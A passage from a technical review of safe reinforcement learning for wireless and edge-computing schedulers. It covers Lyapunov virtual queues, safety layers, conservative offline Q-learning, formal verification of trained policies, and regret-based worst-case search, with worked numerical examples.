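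Constraints can also coordinate many devices. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks*, Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman (2025) let each device solve its own constrained problem. The devices coordinate through a shared vector of constraints instead of a central critic or frequent messages. For example, the two phones that kept colliding on the same edge server could each get a cap on how often they use it, so neither would need to predict what the other will do.

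### Virtual queues

A penalty that rises with each constraint violation behaves much like a queue that grows when a resource is overused. *Lyapunov-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Stable Online Computation Offloading in Mobile-Edge Computing* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents LyDROO, a scheduler based on this idea. LyDROO extends DROO, which treated each time frame separately, to devices whose unprocessed data carries over from one frame to the next.

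Each device *i* has a real queue Q of data waiting to be processed, and a virtual queue Y that exists only as a number in the scheduler. The virtual queue tracks power use against a long-run average limit, 0.08 W in the simulations:

Y ← max(0, Y + ν × (e − 0.08))

Here *e* is the power the device used in the frame and ν is a scaling factor. If Y stays bounded, average power cannot stay above 0.08 W, because a persistent excess would make Y grow without limit.

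The scheduler needs one number for how full all the queues are, and Bi and colleagues use half the sum of their squares, the Lyapunov function. A real queue changes from Q to Q − D + A when the device processes D bits and A new bits arrive. Squaring the new length gives

(Q − D + A)² = Q² + 2Q × (A − D) + (A − D)²

The last term is below some constant on average, so the expected growth of the Lyapunov function in one frame, called the drift, is at most a constant plus the sum of Q × (A − D) over the devices. The same step for the virtual queues adds the sum of Y × (e − 0.08). Bi and colleagues then subtract the processing rate multiplied by a weight V, which sets how much the scheduler values speed over short queues. Arrivals and the power limit are outside the scheduler's control. Once they drop out, what remains is a score to maximise in each frame:

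sum over devices of (Q + V × c) × r − Y × e

where *r* is the device's processing rate and *c* its importance.

Suppose one device has 10 Mbit waiting in every frame, V is 20, *c* is 1 and ν is 1,000, the value in the paper. The device can process 3 Mbit/s at 0.2 W or 2 Mbit/s at 0.06 W. The fast setting scores 90 − 0.2 × Y and the slow one 60 − 0.06 × Y, so the fast one is better while Y is below 214. Two fast frames raise Y from 0 to 240, and two slow frames then lower it to 200. After that, the device repeats a cycle of one fast frame and six slow ones, with an average power of (0.2 + 6 × 0.06) / 7 = 0.08 W. With 40 Mbit waiting, the device would run fast until Y reached 429, so a longer backlog lets it use more power for a while.

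Because the score includes the queues, scheduling decisions based only on the current frame still reflect the past. LyDROO searches for the highest score as DROO does, using a neural network to generate candidate decisions and an exact optimiser to score them, but its network takes both queues of every device as inputs as well as the channel gains.

Bi and colleagues prove three things about the long run. The average processing rate is at least

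optimum − (B + G) / V

the average total length of the real queues is at most

(B + G + V × (optimum − Φ)) / ε

and every device keeps to its average power limit. B is a constant that depends on how much arrivals vary and how fast devices can work. G is the most by which LyDROO's choice can fall short of the best score in any frame. ε is the spare capacity: some policy that ignores the queues must be able to process each device's arrivals with ε to spare while using ε less than the permitted power, and Φ is the rate that policy achieves. A larger V brings the rate closer to the optimum and lets the queues grow in proportion.

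The proof also assumes that channels and arrivals in each frame are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but real traffic varies with the time of day. The bound on the queues also grows without limit as the spare capacity ε approaches zero, so it is weakest in a busy cell, where an operator would most want a guarantee.

Only the assumption about G concerns the neural network. Bi and colleagues tested it by comparing LyDROO with a slower search that comes close to the best score. After training, LyDROO's score was on average about 96% of the search's. But the theorem requires the shortfall to stay below a fixed number, and a 4% shortfall grows with the score, which grows with the queues. If the queues doubled, the shortfall could roughly double. The result is encouraging for normal operation but does not show that the assumption holds in an overloaded system.

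LyDROO's structure helps in practice. DDPG, which learned the whole decision directly, could not keep the queues stable even with three devices that each received 3 Mbit/s. LyDROO also kept the queues stable under much heavier traffic than a method that maximised each frame's rate regardless of the backlog.

### Correcting an action before it takes effect

A scheduler that meets a power limit on average may still exceed it at times. Reyhan and Coleri (2025), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation with Peak Age of Information*, criticise Lyapunov methods for allowing this and check every action instead. They adapt the safety layer, a component from robot navigation that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

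The system has 50 sensors that report to a central controller over a shared radio channel. A sensor's age of information is the time since it took the latest measurement the controller has received, and the peak is the age just before a new report arrives. The probability that the peak exceeds 101 ms must be at most 1%. No sensor may transmit at more than 250 mW, and the transmissions together may fill at most 90% of the schedule.

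A dueling double DQN chooses the packet length for each sensor, and a "teacher" checks the choice against the limits. If the choice breaks a limit, the teacher solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest set of packet lengths that respects all of them, and the sensors use those lengths. The network trains on the corrected action. Its reward is minus the total power, with no penalty for violations.

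The table compares this with the same kind of network and two alternatives without a teacher. A power violation means at least one sensor exceeded its limit during an episode.

| Scheduler | Power violations, 101 ms | Power violations, 81 ms | Schedule violations, 101 ms | Schedule violations, 81 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With teacher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dueling double DQN | 80.7% | 87.4% | 0.09% | 2.6% |
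| Double DQN | 83.9% | 87.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Random choice | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 96% |

Reyhan and Coleri also report that the average sensor exceeded its power limit 1.72% of the time under the dueling double DQN. With 50 sensors, that averages 0.86 violations per episode, so at least one sensor exceeded its limit in most episodes. The per-sensor rate alone does not show this.

The trained networks broke the power limit about twenty times as often as random choice did. A short packet keeps the radio on for less time but needs a stronger signal, so an agent that minimises total power probably favours short packets and pushes sensors with weak channels over their limit. Penalties in the reward did not prevent this, because the saving across all the sensors outweighed the penalty for one sensor exceeding its limit.

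Every scheduler in the table, including the random one, kept within the age limit because Reyhan and Coleri derived a formula that sets the sampling interval and the permitted error rate to respect it. The guarantee therefore depends on the formula being right. With a packet that takes 1 ms and a sensor that reports every 25 ms, the controller has four chances to receive an update within the 101 ms. If each packet fails with probability 0.3 and the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.8%, which the limit allows. If a passing forklift blocks the signal for 100 ms, the four packets fail together with a probability that can be as high as 30%, and the teacher would still accept the plan.

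A study of five drones serving as flying base stations also combined Safe-Deep Q-Learning with a correction of this kind. If the agent proposes a move that would bring two drones within 30 m of each other, a fixed rule makes the drone hover instead. The drones never broke the distance limit in 100 test episodes, whereas an unconstrained multi-agent DQN broke it 20% of the time and a multi-agent PPO with Lagrangian penalties 10% of the time. Neither had the hovering rule, so the comparison mainly measures the rule's effect. Safety reduced capacity, with the drones sending 50 Mbit/s to the ground compared with about 65 Mbit/s for the other two methods. But the rule helped during training, when the agent reached 55 Mbit/s with it and 48 Mbit/s without it.

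The drones must also deliver collision warnings to one another, but the agent had learned to do this without a rule enforcing it. With five drones, every warning arrived. Under the same policy, 84% arrived with six drones and only 52% with ten. The drones share five frequency bands, so perhaps no policy could have delivered every warning with more than five drones. The distance limit, which a rule enforced at every step, held throughout, with the rule intervening on rare occasions at ten drones.

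In the worked example, if the sensor must never be late, a safety layer that checks every decision has to stop the phone from offloading whenever eight tasks are waiting. When the sensor's task follows in only 20% of cases, this adds 0.03 s to the expected total delay of each decision. The layer also relies on the server taking 0.1 s per task. If the server slows down, the layer will allow actions it should block unless someone measures the speed again. Engineers can also add such a layer to a policy that is already trained.

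### Limits on averages and limits on rare events

Lagrangian training and virtual queues control averages, which can hide missed deadlines. Suppose two edge servers each have an average of four tasks waiting, so both satisfy an average limit of five. The first always has four tasks waiting, and each new task takes 0.55 s. The second is empty 80% of the time and has twenty tasks waiting the rest of the time, when each new task takes 2.15 s. With a deadline of 1 s, the first server is never late, but the second is late for 20% of its tasks.

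One remedy is to limit the probability of long delays or queues. *Dynamic computation offloading in multi-access edge computing* bounds the probability that sending and processing a task takes longer than a set time. It converts this bound into a limit on the combined length of the radio-link and server queues, which the scheduler can act on. *Dynamic Task Offloading and Resource Allocation for Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Edge Computing* limits how often task queues may exceed a set length, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to describe how far they exceed it.

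Extreme value theory is needed because very rare events are hard to count. An operator who wants to show that fewer than one task in 100,000 is late would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a late one, which takes over eight hours at ten tasks a second. If conditions change during those hours, the count no longer describes the current system. Extreme value theory needs fewer observations because it assumes that the rare cases follow the same pattern as the moderately bad ones.

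A constrained Markov decision process can also limit a probability, since the average of a cost that is 1 for a late task and 0 otherwise is the probability of being late. But this average covers all tasks and all times, so a scheduler can meet a 1% limit over a day even if half of the tasks are late during a quarter of an hour every evening, as long as few are late otherwise. The operator has to choose the window over which the limit applies, and a shorter window makes the limit harder to meet and to learn.

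### Learning from logged decisions

Constrained agents make mistakes while they learn, and teachers need a model of the system. An operator who has no good simulator and cannot tolerate mistakes may still have months of records, each containing the state, the old scheduler's action, the reward and the next state. DQN can in principle use these records as its replay memory, but this tends to work poorly in practice.

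When an agent learns from logged data, errors arise from actions that the old scheduler never took. Suppose it always ran the phone's task on the phone when twelve tasks were waiting. Offloading would take 1.35 s, but the Q-network has no data on it and predicts 0.8 s. The maximum in DQN's target then picks −0.8, although the best achievable value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the target for the preceding state is 0.18 too high, and the error spreads to earlier states. An agent in a live system would soon try offloading, observe the 1.35 s delay and correct its prediction, but an agent that learns from a fixed log cannot. The maximum also favours overestimates, so the more untried actions there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks best.

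Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = α × average of [ log( sum over a of exp Q(s, a) ) − Q(s, logged action) ] + ½ × average of (Q(s, logged action) − target)²

The second part is the ordinary squared error, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is roughly the amount by which the highest prediction in a state exceeds the prediction for the logged action.

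Take a state with two actions. The network values the logged action at 5 and the untried one at 8. The penalty is

log(e⁵ + e⁸) − 5 = 8.05 − 5 = 3.05

The penalty's slope is 0.95 for the untried action's value and −0.95 for the logged action's, so training pushes the first down and the second up. The squared error keeps the logged action's value near 5 because the log contains its outcome. The log has no outcome for the untried action, so its value falls. The penalty drops to 0.69 when both values are 5 and to 0.05 when the untried action's value reaches 2, by which point it has little effect on either value. The policy now prefers the logged action.

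The penalty is the same whether or not the estimate of 8 is correct. If the untried action really is worth 8, the policy permanently gives up 3 units of reward in this state.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the learned values do not overstate what the policy will achieve on average. Their tests used simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an expert policy gets about 100. On records from a moderately good policy for a one-legged hopping robot, a standard algorithm without the penalty scored 0.8, copying the logged actions scored 29.0 and conservative Q-learning scored 58.0. Conservative Q-learning also did better than copying on records that mixed decisions of different quality, scoring 48.6 against 11.8. Network logs are probably more like this mixture, since operators change their rules over the years.

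### Conservative learning in wireless networks

Lacava, Polese and colleagues (2022), in *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks*, applied the method to traffic steering, the choice of which base station serves each user. They combined the penalty with a technique that mixes several Q-value estimates, and ran the trained agent as an xApp on a real O-RAN controller connected to a simulated network. With up to 126 users and eight base stations, throughput and spectral efficiency averaged 50% higher than with conventional handover rules, and handovers had less overhead.

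The agent trained on more than 40 million data points, all from the simulator. In a simulator, the designer can have the logging policy try whatever seems useful, whereas records from a commercial network mostly show what one cautious rule did. An operator therefore can't infer from the 50% figure what to expect from its own logs. The comparison also doesn't include an optimal solution.

Conservative Q-learning optimises average reward, so it has the same weakness as limits on averages. *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (Eldeeb and Alves, 2025) tests it on a drone that collects data from ten sensors. The middle of the map is a risk area where the drone has a 10% chance of a large penalty. The training data were 3,000 records from the last part of an online DQN agent's training.

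An ordinary DQN failed to learn from these records, and conservative Q-learning improved but did not reach the best policy. Eldeeb and Alves then combined the penalty with distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of only their average. The combined method found the best policy after 20 training passes and spent 1% of its time in the risk area, compared with 10% for the online agent whose experience it learned from.

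Considering the range of outcomes, and not only the average, can change an agent's choice. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 in nine cases out of ten and loses 70 in the tenth, while a detour always earns 1. The shortcut earns 2 on average, so an agent that maximises the average takes it. An agent that judges each route by its worst tenth of outcomes compares −70 with 1 and takes the detour. For a scheduler, the shortcut might be a crowded server that is usually fast.

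Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trade Off Safety*, combine safety constraints with training from a fixed data set. They first fit a generative model to the logged behaviour, then extract a simpler policy that runs fast enough to use.

### What the logs do not contain

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the learned policy scores at least as well as the one that produced the logs, minus an allowance for limited data. The allowance shows how much the logs matter. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the part that depends on the data is proportional to

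√( number of actions / number of times the log contains that action in that state )

Suppose the log has 1,000 visits to a state with two possible actions. If the old scheduler offloaded in half of them, the log has 500 examples of offloading and the term is 0.06. If it offloaded in 1% of them, the log has only ten examples and the term is 0.45, seven times as large. The remaining factor grows with 1 / (1 − γ)², so it is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9. The guarantee can therefore easily become too loose to be useful for a scheduler that plans far ahead.

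Results on the hopping robot illustrate the same limit. Conservative Q-learning scored 10.8 when trained on records from a random policy, 58.0 on records from the moderately good policy and 109.9 on records from an expert. The method can combine good decisions from different parts of a log, but it cannot learn from decisions the log does not contain.

Part of the caution is avoidable. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) use several consecutive logged rewards before relying on an estimated value, which draws the estimates towards what the old policy achieved. They prove that the learned policy is at least as good as the old one and near-optimal. On the standard robot tests, their method clearly beat methods that use one reward at a time. It still adds no evidence about actions that the old policy never tried.

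An edge operator faces two further problems. The guarantee compares total reward, so if the old rule made 10% of critical tasks late, a policy with the same reward may do no better, or may make more of them late and recover the lost reward elsewhere. A new policy also changes the states that follow. If the old rule kept the server's queue below six, the logs contain no queues of six or more. A policy that learns from them to offload slightly more often can push the queue to nine or ten, where no data support its value estimates or its caution.

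Operators can widen the coverage of the logged data by having the old rule occasionally take a random action. At ten decisions a second, a 1% rate yields 8,640 random actions a day. Some of these will make users' tasks late, which offline learning was meant to avoid, but the operator can choose how many to allow and exclude critical tasks.

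## Proving properties of a trained scheduler

A trained policy can stay within its limits in every test and still make a bad decision on an untested input. In formal verification, a solver either proves that a stated property holds for every input in a given range or returns a counterexample. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula, and many scheduling networks are small enough for a solver to search.

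### A network as a list of constraints

Most of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units are enough for a policy for the phone in the worked example. The input is the number *q* of tasks waiting at the edge server, and the units compute

a = max(0, q − 4)

b = max(0, q − 12)

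The output is

y = a − 2b − 4.5

The phone keeps its task if *y* is positive and offloads it if *y* is negative. With eight tasks waiting, *y* is −0.5, so the phone offloads. With nine, *y* is 0.5, so the phone keeps the task, as it should.

Suppose the operator wants to prove that the phone always keeps its task when 9 to 15 tasks are waiting. The solver looks for a counterexample, a value of *q* between 9 and 15 for which *y* is zero or less. If none exists, the property holds.

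Weighted sums are linear, so a solver can use them as they are, but the maximum is not. The usual remedy is the "big-M" encoding, which *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) sets out. It replaces the maximum with four inequalities and a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. For unit *b* they are

b ≥ 0

b ≥ q − 12

b ≤ M × δ

b ≤ q − 12 + M × (1 − δ)

The inequalities allow only b = 0 when δ = 0, and only b = q − 12 when δ = 1. M is a constant no smaller than the largest possible distance between *q* and 12, which is 3 in this range. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for which general-purpose solvers exist.

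Unit *a* needs no switch. When at least nine tasks are waiting, q − 4 is always positive, so *a* equals q − 4. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) calls such units stable. Only unstable units, whose sum can be positive or negative, add to the difficulty.

### Bounds first, then cases

Solvers use bound propagation to find out which units are stable, calculating the range of possible values one layer at a time from the range of the inputs. With *q* between 9 and 15, *a* lies between 5 and 11 and *b* between 0 and 3. The output is therefore at least 5 − 2 × 3 − 4.5 = −5.5, which doesn't show whether it can fall below zero. The bound is so low because it combines the smallest *a*, which occurs at nine tasks, with the largest *b*, which occurs at 15.

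Bounds that are straight lines in *q* avoid this mistake. Between 9 and 15 tasks, *b* never rises above the line from 0 to 3, so b ≤ 0.5 × (q − 9). Putting this into the output gives

y ≥ (q − 4) − (q − 9) − 4.5 = 0.5

The queue length cancels, which proves the property for the whole range. A mixed-integer solver gets the same line if it first lets δ take fractional values, because adding the two upper limits on *b* gives 2*b* ≤ q − 12 + M. With M = 3, this is the line above. With a looser M of 10, the same step gives only y ≥ −6.5, so tighter bounds can greatly reduce the solver's search.

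When the bounds don't settle whether the property holds, the solver splits the problem into cases, here two. With up to 12 tasks waiting, *b* is zero and y = q − 8.5, which is at least 0.5. Above 12, y = 15.5 − q, which is at least 0.5 as long as no more than 15 tasks are waiting. If the operator extends the range to 20 tasks, the second formula can turn negative and the solver returns a counterexample. With 16 tasks waiting, the phone offloads and gets its answer after 1.75 s instead of 1 s. The solver treats *q* as any number, so it might return 15.7 tasks unless someone adds the constraint that *q* is a whole number.

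Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so the smaller CMARS networks, which divide radio capacity among slices and have 64 ReLUs, can produce up to 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 18 billion billion. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, solvers compute bounds for each case and split only the cases that the bounds do not settle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on running this method on graphics processors.

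### DeepRM and the job it always prefers to waiting

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied their tool whiRL 2.0 to DeepRM, a learned scheduler for a computing cluster. DeepRM observes processor and memory use and up to five waiting jobs. It then assigns a probability to each of six actions: starting one of the five jobs, or waiting. The test cluster had ten processors and ten units of memory. A small job used one of each for one time step, and a large job used all of them for 20 steps.

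The previous version of the tool checked three properties. It proved that the network never makes the mistake of rating waiting highest when the cluster is empty and five small jobs are queued. When the cluster is full, the network should rate waiting highest because nothing fits, but the tool found counterexamples with both small and large jobs. Each counterexample is a single input, so they did not show whether the fault was rare.

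Using whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues checked every level of resource use, from empty to full, in one query. They asked whether the network could ever give waiting a higher probability than starting job 2 when the five waiting jobs were identical. The solver proved within seconds that it could not, so the failures on a full cluster were part of a general pattern. The good result on an empty cluster is therefore weaker evidence of good scheduling, since the network would have rated job 2 above waiting whatever the state of the cluster.

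The damage depends on how the cluster treats a request to start a job that does not fit. If it ignores the request and lets time pass, the effect is the same as waiting, and training would not have taught the network to distinguish the two. If the cluster stops a running job to make room, the habit is harmful. The proof also covers only queues of identical jobs, and it shows that waiting is never the most probable action, but not that job 2 is.

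A proof that covers every level of resource use also covers the levels that really occur. However, a counterexample found with these widened inputs may rest on a combination that the real system never produces, so an engineer has to check it against the original problem.

### Comparing two decisions of the same policy

The DeepRM properties specify the right action for a given situation, which is easy to do when the situation is extreme. But nobody knows the right number of resource blocks for a moderately busy slice with a fair signal and three competitors. diffRL, a 2026 framework by Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing two decisions of the same policy. It requires an acceptable relation between the actions π(x) and π(x + s) for every state *x* in a range and every small change *s* within set bounds.

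They use two kinds of property, monotonicity and robustness. Monotonicity means that when one input changes in a known direction and the others stay fixed, the action should not change in the wrong direction. In CMARS, for example, a slice should not get fewer blocks when its signal gets worse. Robustness means that tiny changes to all inputs at once should change the action only slightly.

The two-unit phone policy breaks monotonicity because it keeps the task when 15 tasks are waiting but offloads it when 16 are. An engineer can see that this is wrong without knowing that the correct threshold is nine. Robustness would be a poor requirement for the phone, since even the perfect rule switches from offloading to keeping at some point. Requiring small changes to have small effects makes more sense when there are 30 possible allocations.

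Solvers handle such a property best when the action each decision selects is fixed in advance, but here both decisions depend on the input. diffRL therefore makes two copies of the network and lists every pair of actions that would violate the property. For each pair, it uses the solver to check whether there is a state and a permitted change for which the first copy selects action *i* and the second selects action *j*. A copy selects action *i* when output *i* is at least as large as every other output, which can be written as a list of linear inequalities. The property fails if and only if at least one of these queries has a solution.

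For a CMARS network with 15 outputs, a wrong-way change of eight blocks or more counts as a violation, so 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 pairs of outputs violate the property. With 30 outputs and a limit of 16 blocks, there are 105 such pairs. The robustness property covers changes in both directions, which doubles the numbers to 56 and 210.

Zangooei and colleagues gave every query to three solvers, each with a 600 s limit. Gurobi is a general mixed-integer solver, Marabou works through the cases by logical reasoning, and α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with splitting. A query ends as safe if no solution exists, unsafe if the solver finds one, and unknown if time runs out.

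### From 3 blocks to 29

Every CMARS input runs from 0 to 1, and the properties allowed changes of up to 0.01. In the most striking counterexample, a neural network with two hidden layers and 30 outputs changed its allocation from 3 blocks to 29 after a change of only 0.001. The slice was lightly loaded, with little traffic, few devices and no recent SLA violations. If the scale for signal quality spans 40 dB, 0.001 corresponds to 0.04 dB, which is well within ordinary measurement noise.

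CMARS agents take turns, so a slice that takes 29 of 30 blocks leaves one block for all the agents after it. This may do little harm when the whole cell is quiet. A more serious counterexample came from a network with 15 outputs, where a small permitted change cut a slice's allocation from nine blocks to one while its queues were about half full, many devices were active and it had recently missed its SLA.

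Such jumps are possible because nothing in the network's design marks the outputs for 28 and 29 blocks as neighbours. If the outputs for 3 and 29 blocks are almost tied, a tiny change in the inputs can switch the decision from one to the other. Zangooei and colleagues suspect that training rarely visited the states in their counterexamples, which would explain why the outputs there are poorly ordered.

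The network that jumped from 3 to 29 was one of the two that passed the most queries. One solvable query is enough to break a property, so the share of passed queries is a poor measure of safety. The counterexample also does not show how often such a state occurs in a real cell.

Adding a third hidden layer did not help. With 15 outputs, the three-layer network had substantially more violations than the two-layer one, and more queries went unanswered. No solver was best on every network. Gurobi resolved every query on the two-layer networks but timed out on some of the three-layer ones, and on the three-layer network with 15 outputs, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi.

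### Smaller networks and wider ranges

Zangooei and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Pensieve, an agent that selects one of six bitrates for each piece of a video. They trained one version with about 103,000 weights and another with about 27,000. The two earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries undecided. A designer who wants proofs therefore has good reason to try a small network first.

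The range of inputs matters as much as the size of the neural network. Aurora, an agent that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, has nine inputs in this study. When each input was limited to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. With the full ranges, Gurobi found violations of every property, and the other two solvers reached no answer.

The proofs covered about 4% of the possible input combinations, because each of the nine inputs was limited to 70% of its range and 0.7 to the power 9 is 0.04. For Pensieve, the reduced ranges cut off both ends of each input. On an edge server, those ends would include the nearly empty and the nearly full queue, where a scheduler's worst mistakes are likely to be.

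Some Pensieve queries that the solvers had proved safe became unsafe after further training changed the weights, so an agent that keeps learning in use would need new proofs after each update. Running the 210 robustness queries on a 30-output CMARS network one after another could take one solver up to 35 hours if each query used its full 600 s.

Reward is a weak predictor of where a policy will fail. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward, then searched for the conditions in which each copy failed to slow down on a congested network. Failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent congestion readings in some copies, and on the readings themselves in others.

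### Schedulers that read graphs

Networks that process job graphs become much larger when written out for a solver. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) checked Decima, a learned scheduler for data-processing clusters. Decima passes information along the arrows of each job graph, and writing out these steps gives a network of 140 layers, with a median of about 11,000 units for ten jobs.

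The property was strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot get a job started earlier by overstating its size. A customer who shares an edge server with others would have the same incentive to cheat. Wu, Barrett and colleagues let one user inflate a job's number of tasks and total duration by a factor of up to 20. They chose states in which two jobs had close scores, because cheating was most likely to work there.

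Simple bounds become too loose over so many layers, so their tool, vegas, also works backwards from the forbidden result. This helps with the phone policy even when using the earlier simple bounds. Suppose *y* is zero or less, so that *a* is at most 2b + 4.5. Since *b* is at most 3, *a* is at most 10.5 and *q* at most 14.5. That lowers the limit on *b* to 2.5, which lowers the limit on *q* to 13.5. Repeating these steps lowers the limits to 1.5 for *b* and 11.5 for *q*. Now *b* must be zero, so *a* is at most 4.5. But *a* is at least 5 in this range, so the forbidden result is impossible.

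In a test with inflation of up to eight times, forward bounds alone proved none of 298 cases, and adding the backward pass proved 119 without any search. With a full search and inflation of up to 20 times, vegas proved the property in most of the 298 cases and found about 20 counterexamples. Decima can therefore be cheated in some situations, but these cases were deliberately hard and do not show how often this would happen in normal use. Each new set of jobs also needs its own proof.

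### Several decisions in a row

Most of these proofs concern a single decision. Amir and colleagues extended theirs to runs of unlimited length with a technique called k-induction. For example, they proved that Aurora must eventually send faster if the network stays in excellent condition. The solver searched for two successive decisions, starting from any state, in which conditions were excellent and Aurora did not speed up either time. It found none, so under such conditions Aurora speeds up at least once in every two decisions.

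That proof took a few seconds. The matching property for poor conditions involved five successive decisions, so checking it required five linked copies of the network and took about 4.5 hours. Aurora's network had only 48 hidden units in this test.

Wu, Barrett and colleagues analysed Decima over five scheduling decisions, comparing methods on 30 starting states. In 22 of these states, vegas proved that inflating a job could not get it scheduled earlier, and in the other eight it found a way to cheat. The cases are not a random sample, so 8 in 30 does not estimate the general risk.

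A proof over many steps needs a model of how the system responds, because each decision changes the next input. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe methods that compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, but these sets grow looser with every step. Other methods express requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "eventually", but the combined model can become exponentially larger than the original system. Control theory offers certificates, functions that show a system can never leave a safe region. If a certificate is a neural network, it also has to be verified. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification.

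Probabilistic methods scale better than exact ones, but their results are not certain. Some estimate how likely the policy is to select an unsafe action when its inputs are uncertain, and others sample whole runs and attach a confidence level to the result. A third group estimates which part of the input range leads to unsafe actions. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 s to map that part, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 s with an error of 0.06%. Such a map would show whether a jump like the one in CMARS is confined to a small part of the input range, but only traffic data can show how often a real cell's inputs fall there.

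### What a proof leaves out

Suppose a solver has proved that a phone offloads only when fewer than nine tasks are waiting. If ten phones run this policy and all observe eight waiting tasks at the same moment, all ten offload without breaking the proven rule. The last task then has 17 others ahead of it and takes 1.85 s. According to Marzari and colleagues, it is an open question when checking agents one by one is enough to guarantee the safety of a team.

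Memory also makes proofs harder. If an agent carries a summary of the past from one decision to the next, a proof should cover only the summaries that real histories can produce, but no practical method identifies these exactly. Including impossible summaries produces false alarms. Tang and Wong's agents avoid part of this problem because their LSTM reads a fixed table of recent loads, but LSTM units are not piecewise linear, so the simple encoding above cannot be used.

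Attention, which newer schedulers use to handle any number of servers, is also hard to encode. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe used image-recognition Transformers cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists many cases from a Transformer benchmark that only one tool proved, each in under 2 s.

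Solvers also contain bugs. In the 2025 competition, the organisers counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool that samples inputs and does not offer proofs produced 55 of them, and two verifiers that do offer proofs produced the other seven. The organisers also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that proofs treat the network as a mathematical formula, while the deployed network adds rounded numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. Rounding could decide the action where two outputs are almost tied, as they probably are in the CMARS counterexamples.

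The largest gap is in choosing which properties to prove. A proof for 9 to 15 waiting tasks does not show that the phone policy fails at 16, and a policy that always selects the same action passes every monotonicity and robustness test. Zangooei and colleagues suggest finding properties automatically, by looking for inputs that consistently push the agent's action in one direction. That could save work, but a fault as consistent as DeepRM's preference for job 2 over waiting might then be mistaken for intended behaviour.

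Some failures originate outside the neural network. If the edge server slows down and the queue length does not reflect it, every proof about the phone's policy still holds, even though the policy is now wrong.

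## Finding worst cases and overriding the policy at run time

Engineers can find failures that solver-based proofs miss by running the policy and the network together in a simulator and searching for the conditions that do the most damage. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents ReGuard, a tool that does this and also turns the failures it finds into run-time corrections.

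### Regret measures avoidable failures

Searching for the conditions in which the policy earns the lowest reward mostly finds conditions in which every policy does badly. Suppose the radio link fails just as the phone in the worked example gets a task three times the usual size. The phone has to compute the task itself, which takes 3 s, and no scheduler could do better. If instead the edge server slows to half its speed and the policy still offloads with eight tasks waiting, the user waits 0.85 s longer than necessary. A search for low reward returns the link failure rather than the slow server, even though a better policy could reduce the delay only in the second case.

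Regret compares the policy with the best known policy under the same conditions:

regret(e) = J(best known policy, e) − J(tested policy, e)

Here *e* is a scenario, a sequence of conditions the policy can't control, such as link speeds or arriving jobs, and J is the expected total reward in that scenario. If the reward is minus the delay, the regret is 0 for the broken link and 0.85 for the slow server.

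ReGuard measures the policy's loss against the best of a few simple heuristics run on each scenario, whereas Golla and colleagues computed the exact optimum. The optimum is at least as good as any heuristic, so the policy's real loss is at least as large as the measured one. It may be much larger, since even the best tuned rules in Golla and colleagues' systems fell well short of the optimum.

### ReGuard on the Park load balancer

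The controller closest to edge scheduling in the ReGuard study is Park, which assigns each arriving job to one of ten servers with different speeds. Its neural network observes an estimate of the outstanding work at each server and the size of the new job. The reward falls with the total time that jobs spend in the system. ReGuard works as follows:

1. A second reinforcement learning agent generates the workload. It chooses the size of each job and the time until the next one, within limits that keep the workload realistic.
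2. ReGuard runs Park and three heuristics on exactly the same jobs, each with its own copy of the queues. The heuristics choose the shortest queue, the fastest server or the server with the least completion time.
3. The generating agent's reward is Park's regret, so it learns to produce workloads on which Park fails and a simple rule succeeds.
4. On the workloads with the highest regret, ReGuard compares Park's decisions with those of the successful heuristic. It labels each state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain", and abstains when the regret is small or the right correction is unclear.
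5. A rule learner turns the labelled states into threshold rules, with thresholds set at percentiles of the values seen in normal operation.

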